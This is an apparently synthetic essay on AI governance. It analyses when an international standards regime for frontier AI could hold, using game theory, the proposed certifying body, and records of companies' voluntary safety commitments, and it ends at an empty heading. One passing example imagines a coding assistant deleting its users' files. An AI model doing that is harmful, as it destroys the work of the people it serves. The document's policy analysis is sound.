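# When an international standards regime for AI can hold: the size of the lead, the time available and the number of capable developers

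## What a standardisation regime for AI is and what it is said to need

A standardisation regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of common standards and the bodies that write, revise, check and enforce them across countries. It would aim to hold developers of the most capable AI systems to the same rules for testing their systems, protecting them from theft and releasing them. Proposals usually concern "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. Private companies build most of these models, chiefly in the United States and China. Efforts towards an international agreement were still at a very early stage in July 2026, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

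A regime can be one organisation or several. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", in which several institutions each cover part of the field. Either way, a regime holds if the developers whose conduct matters accept it and keep to it. Three conditions recur in discussions of when that could happen. The first is that no developer is far ahead of the rest and unwilling to join. The second is that enough time remains before AI transforms society, with capability rising gradually until then. The third is that several developers have similar ability.

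### Standards and the bodies that write them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi choose this definition over a wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which also covers the rules of business consortia and open-source communities. The wider definition suits the question of a regime better, since it is far from clear that ISO would write the rules that matter most. A standard, then, is a documented, agreed specification for a product or process, and it is voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes it binding.

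Product standards fix details such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the protocol a laptop uses to join a Wi-Fi network. Process standards describe how an organisation should work, for instance how it manages information security. A safety standard for AI could take either form. *Safety standards: a framework for AI regulation* proposes a simple template that pairs a triggering condition, based on some property of an AI system, with obligations that apply once a system meets it. In its example, if a system can replicate autonomously, the developer must spend at least 5% of the training costs on information-security audits, over one month, before deploying it.

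ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on digital technology since 1987. By 2019 it had published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, and one of its subcommittees (SC 42) works on AI. Experts join these committees through their national standards bodies. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose historical field is telephones and networks, are the "Big Three" that the World Trade Organization (WTO) formally recognises. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association rather than a body of national members, wrote the Ethernet and Wi-Fi protocols and began a series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. In Europe, three regional organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write standards, some of them at the request of the European Commission. Organisations that states created by treaty form a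 separate class. Among them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) governs standards for nuclear safety, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) governs those for international air travel.

Newer bodies now compete with all of these. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up publish technical reports that work much like standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are well placed for this work because they have technical expertise, convening power and the status of a government body. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that companies adopt few international standards, partly because the newer bodies' documents cover the same ground. (The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is an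 exception.) Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" specifications to more agile partners. Their case study is bias in language models, and they do not claim it is representative, so the finding applies to catastrophic risks only by analogy. Still, consensus on how to contain a system that no one has yet built is unlikely to be easier to write down than consensus on bias.

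### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Most standards begin as advice, and O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how that advice usually becomes law in the United States. Safety experts across an industry informally converge on good practice. A private standards body then turns some of that practice into a precise standard, through a procedure open to all interested parties. Legislators or regulators cite the standard in a rule, which saves them from writing the technical detail themselves, and ISO may later harmonise the standard with those of other countries. In the European Union, legislators often pass a law in general terms first, and the European standards bodies then supply the detail. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to have complied with the law.

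*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), which argues that international standards could help govern AI, describes several ways besides legal citation to get standards adopted. Governments write standards into their purchasing contracts, as the US Department of Defense does for software. Multinational companies require their suppliers to follow them. A firm that follows a recognised standard may pay lower insurance premiums and be better able to defend itself if sued. Where one large market makes a standard compulsory, multinationals often find it cheaper to comply everywhere, which gives them a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule so that local competitors bear the same cost. For example, once US regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals applied to DuPont, the company lobbied for a global ban.

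Trade law puts limited pressure on states to adopt international standards. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist. The agreement does not compel any state to regulate, and it permits departures for urgent reasons of safety or national security. Members have also rarely litigated. Cihon's count for 2015 is about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 expressions of concern and six disputes.

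These levers have led firms to adopt standards before. By 2017 organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The environmental standard ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification can cost a firm over $100,000 per facility. Cihon draws a modest lesson from this, since ISO 14001 did not solve the world's environmental problems. He also distinguishes two kinds of standard. Firms adopt some in their own interest because everyone gains from compatibility, while others need an enforcer because each firm would gain by ignoring them. Safety standards for AI are mostly of the second kind.

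### Cihon's case and the limit he concedes

Cihon worries about regulatory competition, in which countries that want an AI industry may court developers with lax oversight and so put pressure on other countries to do the same. He thinks international standards could help in three ways. They could spread good practice, such as designs that fail safely. They could make development more efficient by removing duplicated work and barriers to trade. And they could build trust among rival developers and states, because outsiders can learn something about a laboratory's practices from its public commitment to a known standard, without the laboratory exposing its secrets. He expects early, shallow agreements to prepare the way for stronger ones, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol, under which states accepted and enforced real limits.

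The claim about efficiency is in tension with the other two. Cheaper development draws in more research money, and faster research may intensify the race that makes developers cut corners. Cihon replies that safety standards with enforcement, and the trust they create, can offset this effect, so the argument depends on the standards being enforced.

Cihon concedes that market forces do little to bring about standards for fundamental research. A customer can insist on a certificate for a product, and a regulator can stop an uncertified product at the border. But a laboratory experiment has no customer, and the WTO agreement covers only products and the processes related to them. The incentive to follow a standard weakens the further an activity is from a sale, and Cihon knows of no precedent for standards that govern approaches to fundamental research. In a later comment on the post by O'Keefe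 and colleagues, he added that standards do not easily influence the leaders of a field. They spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else and so raise the minimum level of practice.

This is a serious concession for a regime aimed at the most capable developers, because the new dangers would arise in their work, possibly during training or internal use before any sale. If ordinary commerce will not spread standards to these developers, states and the developers themselves have to introduce them deliberately. Whether they will depends on what each stands to gain or lose against its rivals.

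### A concrete design: certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such regime. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agree on minimum standards for the oversight of frontier AI. The IAIO would certify jurisdictions by judging whether each state's system of oversight meets those standards. National regulators would license, inspect and punish individual firms under national law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the scheme as one route to international standards, alongside the continuing work of existing bodies, and notes that the IAIO could be part of the United Nations or independent of it.

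The regime would be enforced through access to markets. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs there. After some lead time, a state would have to enact these bans itself to keep its own certificate. International rules are normally hard to enforce because each state would rather leave the trouble and expense to others. Under this requirement, a state that failed to enforce the bans would lose its own market access, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

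The design borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It differs from an agency modelled on the IAEA, a comparison OpenAI's founders made popular in 2023, because no international official would implement standards inside a firm. Trager and colleagues think this gives states with leading developers less reason to worry about inspectors taking industrial secrets, and lets a domestic regulator respond quickly to a breach. States without such regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them. The proposal allows a small group to found the organisation and admit others later. It recommends that the process start with a global summit and that states agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit, leaving the standards for later.

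Two features limit what the scheme could do. It covers only civilian AI, which excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could in principle remove a project from the regime by taking it over. The sanction is exclusion from other countries' markets and chips, which is a serious threat to a state that depends on both, but much less so to one that makes or controls the chips, has a large home market and hosts the leading developer.

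### The argument in premises

The three conditions are an attempt to say when threats and inducements of this sort would be enough. Some vocabulary is necessary first. A capable developer is a company or state project able to build systems at or near the most advanced level. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead, which one can state in months, in capability or in computing power. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would compare with those of the industrial revolution. The argument then runs:

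1. A regime holds only if each capable developer whose conduct matters expects to do better inside the rules than outside them, either because it gains from them or because the others can make staying out costly.
2. A developer with a large lead expects to do well with no agreement at all. If it is also uncooperative, so that no price the others can offer or impose would bring it in, the regime fails. So no developer may be both far ahead and uncooperative.
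3. Governments and standards bodies need years to agree on rules, write them and build the means of checking them. So many years must remain before transformative AI.
4. Rules that fit one generation of systems must still roughly fit the next, and a small lead must not become a decisive one before anybody can react. So capability must rise gradually.
5. A developer accepts restraint in exchange for the restraint of others, which is worth little to it unless those others could catch or overtake it. So several developers must be close in capability, a state called parity.
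6. Therefore a regime is likely to hold where all of these conditions obtain, and unlikely to hold where they do not.

Premises 3 and 4 are often treated as one claim about "timelines", but they differ. Timelines are long if transformative AI is many years away. They are shallow if capability rises gradually both before and after it arrives, rather than steeply, as in a "fast takeoff". Long timelines tend to be shallow, because spreading the same progress over more years makes the average rise more gradual. But progress could stall for fifteen years and then leap, which would give institutions plenty of time to prepare but almost no time to react once the leap began. Steepness also affects the size of a lead, since a six-month lead is twice as large a gap in capability when capability is rising twice as fast.

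The argument combines several parts, which the literature treats more often as variables than as conditions. In a 2022 post, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketch six scenarios in which transformative AI turns out well, then list what the scenarios depend on. The list includes timelines (when transformative AI arrives) and takeoff speed (how fast AI improves after that). They call takeoff fast if AI clearly outperforms humans at nearly everything within a year of becoming transformative. The list also includes power asymmetries between developers and the number of developers. They note that cooperation is harder to create among a hundred developers than among five or fewer, which implies an upper limit on the number, whereas premise 5 sets a minimum.

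Two of Hobbhahn and colleagues' scenarios bear on premise 2, and they support different conclusions about it. In one, the United States and China lead the world into an agreement that restricts advanced AI, sets standards for its development and audits compliance. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that this works only if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate and can keep the unwilling in check. In the other, a single government project gains such a large head start that it can devote substantial resources to safety, and the rest see that they cannot win and come to terms with it. A few holdouts do not matter, because the coalition around the leader can make non-compliance ruinous. Hobbhahn and colleagues doubt that anyone would get so far ahead, or that rivals could judge the gap accurately. Even so, the scenario shows that a large lead does not by itself prevent a regime, since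 a willing leader might found one.

A third scenario comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Within ten years of the first transformative AI, several international companies have deployed powerful systems, governments have made safety a priority, and safeguards improve faster than any one system learns to evade them. Hobbhahn and colleagues rate this scenario more plausible than one in which the technical problem proves easy. They expect it to break down if AI systems' intelligence rises too steeply for safeguards to keep pace.

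The research group Convergence Analysis argues that a strategy for governing AI should either succeed in every plausible scenario or say which plan to follow in which, where a scenario is a combination of variables such as the timeline, the takeoff speed and the difficulty of technical safety. Three broad strategies suit different scenarios. Cooperative development, which includes a standards regime, regulates developers through national and international rules. It does best when timelines are long and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) is easy, because ordinary institutions then have time to adapt and developers can be regulated more lightly. On very short timelines, the temptation to race or defect is too strong for it to work. The case for one country or alliance seeking strategic advantage grows stronger as timelines shorten, provided alignment is not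 too hard. If alignment is very hard and little time remains, the case for a global moratorium is stronger than for either of the other strategies.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Of these conditions, the absence of a far-ahead, uncooperative developer comes closest to being necessary, and Hobbhahn and colleagues describe it as necessary for their scenario of cooperation between the powers. But this is nearly true by definition. If an "uncooperative" developer is one that will refuse to join no matter what incentives or penalties the others can use, then a regime that needs its participation cannot get it. The substantive question is how large a lead would make a developer with ordinary interests uncooperative in this sense.

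Long timelines are necessary only in the weak sense that there must be enough years to build the institution the regime requires. A small coalition with borrowed rules needs fewer years than a new treaty body. But more time is not always better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that the longer states delay an arrangement, the more widely the hardware may spread and the harder it becomes to verify that nobody is cheating. Shallow timelines help for the same reason as long ones, and they matter more when the lead is small but real.

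Parity among developers is helpful at most. It overlaps with the first condition, since developers who are level have no runaway leader among them, and the scenario of the willing leader doesn't require it. Parity gives each developer a reason to want the others bound. It may also give each a reason to race, and premise 5 doesn't determine which reason is stronger.

Even together, these conditions are not sufficient, because a regime could meet them all and still have nothing effective to put in its standards. The same 2025 proposal, which argues for a halt to development, says that nobody, including international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A regime also needs political will. The London think tank Chatham House holds that enforceable agreements are currently untenable for both leading powers. Its reasons do not depend on one side being far ahead: the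 United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it wishes, and China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system.

Leicht goes further in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, arguing that national interest, political incentive and timing make meaningful international governance before transformative AI nearly impossible. His point about timing makes premise 3 an argument against the regime, since institutions that need years are no use if there isn't that much time. He would instead put most of the effort into improving how states respond once such systems are in use.

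## Standards that enforce themselves and standards that must be enforced

The three conditions matter a great deal for standards that need an enforcer but little for those that firms adopt for compatibility, a distinction Cihon draws. In *International "Standards" and International Governance* (working paper 2000, journal version 2001), the political scientists Abbott and Snidal trace the difference to the kind of externality, or effect of one party's choice on others. Some products become more useful as more people adopt the same design, so the parties face a coordination problem. With pollution and similar harms, part of the harm each party causes falls on others, and the parties face a prisoner's dilemma.

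Abbott and Snidal add a second distinction, between physical or technological effects and the effects of one state's policies on another. Roberts and Ziosi apply the resulting four types to AI. They find little demand for interoperability standards for advanced systems, since one company's model seldom has to work with another's. Most of the effort goes into reducing harm and reconciling the rules of different jurisdictions. AI safety therefore has the least need for interoperability standards, which spread most easily.

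### Three games

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each make one choice without knowing the other's. Each cell of the tables lists illustrative payoffs, Alpha's first and Beta's second. The simplest case is a pure coordination game, such as the choice of a plug or a file format.

| | Beta uses format A | Beta uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha uses format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alpha uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

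Once both developers use format A, one that switches alone gets 0 instead of 2. Neither has to trust the other, inspect it or care about the future. They only have to settle on the same format, which a standards body can bring about by announcing one, and a dominant firm can bring about too. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the chip designer Nvidia's computing platform, which became a de facto standard for training AI models without any committee's approval.

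Sometimes both developers want a common standard but disagree about which one. For example, Alpha may have built its tools around evaluation method A, and Beta around method B. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game the Battle of the Sexes.

| | Beta uses method A | Beta uses method B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha uses method A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Alpha uses method B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either agreement would enforce itself, because even the developer whose method was rejected gets a payoff of 2 by complying and 0 by leaving. Reaching agreement is harder, since each developer has a reason to hold out for its own method. The stronger developer will probably get its method adopted, which may be unfair but does not prevent a standard from being agreed.

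A standard that requires an expensive safety test and delays release must be enforced. If both developers run the test, the public is safer and neither loses ground to the other. But a developer that skips the test while its rival runs it reaches the market first.

| | Beta tests | Beta skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alpha skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Beta does, Alpha does better by skipping the tests. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Beta tests, and 1 instead of 0 if Beta skips. Beta is in the same position, so both skip and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both tested. Publishing a standard does not change this, because the developers already know which outcome is better. The three conditions matter mainly for standards like this one, which must be enforced.

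### Repetition and the weight on the future

Developers release models repeatedly, so a developer that breaks a rule today can suffer for it later. The standard analysis uses four payoffs, all from one developer's point of view:

- T, the temptation, is what it gets by skipping the test while the other runs it.
- R, the reward, is what it gets when both run the test.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets when both skip.
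- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets by testing while the other skips.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. A fifth quantity, w, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer puts on the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

Now suppose each developer tests as long as the other has always tested, and skips for ever after any breach. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A developer that keeps to the rule receives R in every round, which is worth

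R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A developer that breaks it receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Keeping the rule is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

**w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how much worse mutual defection is than successful cheating. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that weight, keeping the rule and breaking it are both worth 6. If the weight w is 0.8, keeping the rule is worth 15 and breaking it 9, so the standard can hold without a court or inspectorate to punish anyone.

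A large lead changes P because it affects what the leader expects once cooperation has ended. The time available changes w. The condition does not include S, although S determines how much a developer loses by trusting a rival that cheats.

Cooperation is possible when the condition holds, but mutual skipping is also stable at any value of w, since neither developer gains by testing alone. Tingley notes that experiments and studies of international relations often link a longer "shadow of the future" to more cooperation, which gives the basic mechanism some empirical support. The mechanism also requires each developer to see what the other did, which is much easier for a published document than for a security practice inside a laboratory.

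### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that assigning each standard to just one of the three games misdescribes the problem states usually face. Earlier theorists had treated product standards and air-traffic conventions as coordination games, and arms-control agreements as prisoner's dilemmas. But an arms treaty can take many forms, and states disagree about which they prefer, so they have to bargain before there is anything to enforce. A shared safety test for AI would involve both bargaining and enforcement, because Alpha and Beta would first argue over the method and each would then be tempted to skip the agreed test.

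Fearon's model puts the stages in sequence. Two states first bargain over two deals, each of which favours one of them. Both lose by holding out, until one gives way, and they then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. His condition for enforcement is the one above in continuous time, with w = e^(−rΔ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, r is the rate at which a state discounts the future, and Δ is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach. Slow detection therefore weakens enforcement in the same way as impatience. Suppose a developer gives a payoff one year away a weight of 0.8. With the payoffs above, a standard can survive if rivals take three years to detect cheating, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. If they take four years, the weight falls to 0.41 and the standard fails.

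The result for bargaining is less familiar. A longer shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but also makes its terms more valuable, since the winner will enjoy them for longer. Each side therefore holds out longer. Let the deals be worth x and y per year to the first state, with x larger than y, and 1 − x and 1 − y to the second. Let c₁ and c₂ be their yearly costs without an agreement. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

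(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and the cost for each state is 0.5, the expected delay is 2.5 years at a discount rate of 10% a year and five years at 5%. Patience therefore postpones a regime's start, although it helps the regime survive. Under the formula, raising the cost of having no agreement or making the two deals more alike would shorten the delay.

Fearon also concludes that states which expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and may accept any terms because they don't intend to keep them. Quick agreement on a demanding pledge on AI may therefore mean only that no state expects to be held to it. Fearon's other conclusion is that power affects which deals can last. A state that loses little from having no agreement is less willing to abide by a deal that disadvantages it, so those deals tend to favour that state.

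### Sorting standards for AI

Most AI standards combine these problems in different proportions. The table groups five common types by the main difficulty each faces after the parties agree on a text.

| Type of standard | Closest game | Main cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Pure coordination | Changing a few documents |
| Model documentation | Coordination with rival preferences; a prisoner's dilemma where full disclosure is damaging | Revealing weaknesses or trade secrets |
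| Evaluation methods | Coordination with rival preferences over the method; a prisoner's dilemma over running the tests and acting on the results | Staff, computing power and delay |
| Security of model weights | Prisoner's dilemma, softened by the developer's interest in its own secrets | Money and slower research |
| Limits on training or deployment | Prisoner's dilemma | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals |

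Terminology is the easiest case because no developer gains much by using a private vocabulary. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines basic concepts in AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that standards bodies worked mainly on terminology at first and, as of 2024, had only recently begun to shift towards process and management. We would expect this order from the games, but committees also need agreed terms before they can write anything else.

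Developers can agree on a documentation template for reporting a model's abilities much as they would on a file format, but a developer that fills in the section on dangerous behaviour honestly may lose customers to one that leaves it vague. A shared evaluation method lets everybody compare results, and is easy to follow until a bad result would delay a release. Evaluation standards may therefore spread widely without much effect on which models developers release.

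The same 2024 paper matches types of standard to groups of countries. It considers a group built around the United States and China best suited to standards that create trust and a safety baseline, such as plans for responding to incidents. It assigns safety thresholds for frontier models, which could stop a release, to the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, which include the United States but not China. Under this division, the standards most tempting to defect from would begin without China, one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

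Mueller and Yoo defend private, voluntary standards as the best available way to govern AI. They concede that such standards bind nobody and that industry may capture the bodies that write them, but argue that the standards should be compared with real legislation, which is slow and often poorly informed. They cite the record of standards in digital technology, from the internet and mobile networks to cybersecurity. Much of that record concerns systems that had to connect with one another, so it is good evidence for private standards on terminology and formats but much weaker evidence for private limits on deployment.

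### How far developers have kept voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments offer a rough test of this distinction, because they ask developers to take both easy and burdensome steps with no penalty for failure. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on the testing, security and transparency of their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

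The variation between indicators is more informative than the average:

- All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for which Wang and colleagues see an obvious commercial motive.
- The eight companies that make audio or visual models averaged 84% on marking the origin of generated content. Six of them sit on the steering committee of the industry coalition that writes the relevant standard.
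- Every company had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.
- On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and only the lower figure fits the company scores they describe.

The table broadly follows this order, but the evidence has weaknesses. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Cost also doesn't fully explain the scores. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is fairly cheap, and none satisfied the vague commitment to help citizens understand AI.

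It is also hard to show that the commitments caused the high scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's co-authors, had told MIT Technology Review for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) that the companies might have taken the same measures anyway. The earliest signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, a gap that Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the first group's existing business practices.

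More demanding commitments have fared worse. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks and setting red lines by February 2025. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by that deadline. It gave its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic and failed six companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index on evidence up to 3 June, and the top-ranked company, Anthropic, received a C+ overall, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities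 grow* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group and the grades are matters of judgement, but the changes to the pledges are a more concrete finding.

The panel criticised these changes as moving the goalposts, which is fair given the plain meaning of the earlier pledges. In the repeated game, though, a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do was never a stable strategy, because it risks the payoff S indefinitely. A promise to pause if others pause is closer to the strategy that can sustain cooperation. But it helps only if each developer can see whether the others have paused and one of them is willing to pause first. Otherwise they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing.

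The voluntary accord that leading American developers signed at the White House in September 2026 provides neither. It is 308 words long, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and asks laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

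### Accidents as an enforcer

One objection is that safety standards aren't really like pollution limits. A developer whose system causes an accident may lose customers, face lawsuits and invite regulation, so it has its own reasons to test.

Suppose a developer that skips the test expects to bear a loss h, equal to the added chance of an accident multiplied by its own share of the damage. Skipping then yields 5 − h if the rival tests and 1 − h if the rival skips, while testing still yields 3 and 0. If h is more than 2, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the standard enforces itself. If h is between 1 and 2, the developers are playing Chicken, in which each prefers to skip if the other tests and to test if the other skips. If h is below 1, the prisoner's dilemma remains, but cooperation is easier to sustain because the weight each developer must place on future payoffs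 falls from 0.5 to (2 − h)/4, which is 0.375 when h is 0.5.

The objection is therefore right for some risks. It holds best where the harm comes soon after release, observers can trace it to one developer, and the developer or its paying customers suffer most of it. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files fits this description, but a model that helps someone attack a third party fits it badly, particularly if nobody can show which model the attacker used. Theft of model weights falls in between. A developer will pay to protect its trade secrets, but only up to what they are worth to it, and the thief may do far more damage than that to others.

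However much damage a catastrophe does, a company cannot lose more than everything it has, so h has a ceiling. The developer's own estimate of the risk also matters, and the most optimistic developer has the least reason to test. Competition makes being first more valuable, which raises the h needed to justify testing. If being first were worth 9 instead of 5, h would have to exceed 6 before testing was the better choice whatever the rival did. KSL's account of the industry in October 2026 suggests that the commercial penalty had been modest so far, since the sector kept growing through a year in which companies disclosed their models' involvement in cyberattacks. However, growth across a whole sector is weak evidence about the losses of any one firm.

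The objection applies more strongly to states than to companies, because states bear more of the damage. Verdier (2014) argues that states have their own interest in reducing a cross-border harm that also falls at home, so an informal regime forms with little negotiation between them. They prefer a treaty when the harm falls only abroad. By this reasoning, governments would probably restrain AI systems that endanger their own hospitals or power grids without waiting for others. They would have less reason to spend money preventing misuse in other countries, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might tolerate some danger at home as well.

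Outside enforcement may even do harm where developers or states already have their own good reasons to comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of individual contracts that coercive penalties can crowd out voluntary compliance, and they suggest that the same could happen between states. This is a reason to enforce standards on terminology, documentation and ordinary product reliability only lightly. The concern applies less to limits on training or deployment, where there is much less voluntary compliance to lose.

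## A large lead in the hands of a developer that will not cooperate

The leading developer gives up the most under limits on training or deployment, because it has the most capable system to hold back. The first condition concerns that developer. How much the condition rules out depends on what counts as a large lead and what makes a developer uncooperative.

### What makes a lead large and a developer uncooperative

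The size of a lead depends on what the holder can do before others catch up. Let L be the time until the nearest rival catches up, and D the time the leader needs to get so far ahead that no rival could close the gap. A lead is large when L exceeds D. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead could get that far ahead by using its systems to automate most of its own research. If this would take four months, the lead is large, but if it would take two years, the same lead is small.

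The gap at any one moment is an imperfect guide to L. A rival that is six months behind and covers a month and a half of the leader's progress every month needs a year to catch up. If the leader stops to run safety tests, the same rival needs only four months. D also varies with the advantage sought. A company may be far enough ahead to capture a market while its country is still far from having a military advantage that others could not counter.

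A developer's outside option is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. Many developers will reject the first terms they hear, but they are only unwilling, since a better offer or a credible threat may change their minds. A developer is uncooperative if its outside option is still better than the best terms the others can offer, even after they have imposed every penalty they can. A large lead can turn an unwilling developer into an uncooperative one because it improves the developer's outside option and weakens the others' means of pressure.

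The outside option is what a developer expects to get without an agreement, so a developer that overrates its chances or underrates the danger of an accident may refuse terms that would benefit it. A company also answers to a government that can bind it by law, so an unwilling company is a serious obstacle to an international regime mainly when its government is unwilling too. This is why most of the dispute concerns countries.

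### Four combinations of lead and attitude

| | Willing leader | Unwilling leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Small lead** | The leader bargains with near equals over whose rules to adopt | The others can overtake the leader or make refusal expensive |
| **Large lead** | The leader can found the regime and press others to join | The others have too little to offer or threaten, and the regime fails |

The condition excludes only the case in the lower right-hand corner, where a developer with a large lead will not cooperate. A developer with a small lead takes a risk if it refuses, because a rival may have overtaken it by the time the others agree on rules, and it would then face rules that others wrote. If the leader has a large lead and is willing to cooperate, a regime may be easier to set up than it would be among equals.

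A change of government, a frightening accident or a better offer could make the leader willing to cooperate, so reducing its lead is not the only remedy. The condition also does not cover trailing developers that refuse to join, which can matter a great deal if their systems are dangerous enough to harm the members.

### How a lead changes the price of agreement

Cooperation in the repeated game requires w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where P is the payoff once cooperation has ended. A lead affects this threshold mainly by raising P for the leading developer. If that developer expects to win the race without an agreement, the threat that others will stop cooperating does little to deter it from defecting. With T = 5 and R = 3 as before, the required weight is 2/(5 − P), which rises as P rises.

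| Leader's payoff without cooperation (P) | Required weight on the future (w) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

Since w is always below 1, cooperation becomes impossible once P reaches R. Above that point, the leader prefers the punishment to the reward. Well before then, rivals have much less time to detect a breach. For a developer that gives a payoff one year away a weight of 0.8, that time falls from three years when P is 1 to about five months when P is 2.8. The follower, by contrast, becomes easier to hold to the rule. If its own P falls from 1 to 0.2, the weight it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.42, but that doesn't help when the leader is the one with a reason to leave.

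One objection is that a lead also reduces T. A developer that is a year ahead can spend two months on tests and still release first, so it gains little by skipping them. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the required weight at P = 2.8 is 0.71, and if T is 3.2, it is only 0.5. The objection holds for undemanding rules, such as a short testing period, but much less for a limit that would let rivals catch up. If P exceeds R, lowering T cannot make the agreement hold.

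A more important reply is that R need not be equal for both sides. Suppose the leader's P is 3.2 and the follower's is 0.8. On equal terms each would get 3 from cooperation, so the leader would refuse. But the two sides together get 6 from cooperation and only 4 without it. If the follower makes concessions that raise the leader's share to 4 and reduce its own to 2, the leader needs a weight of only 0.56 and the follower one of 0.71. The follower might concede access to a market, rules modelled on the leader's own practice, or more votes in the body that revises the rules. Penalties can also help, by lowering the leader's P. If exclusion from foreign markets cut it from 3.2 to 1.7, the leader would accept even equal terms at a weight of 0.61.

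A regime can therefore hold despite a large lead, though on unequal terms, until the others run out of concessions to offer and penalties to impose. In AI they may run out quickly, because a leading state may want most of all to keep its lead, and a follower that agrees to that has little reason left to join.

### Dominant firms and powerful states

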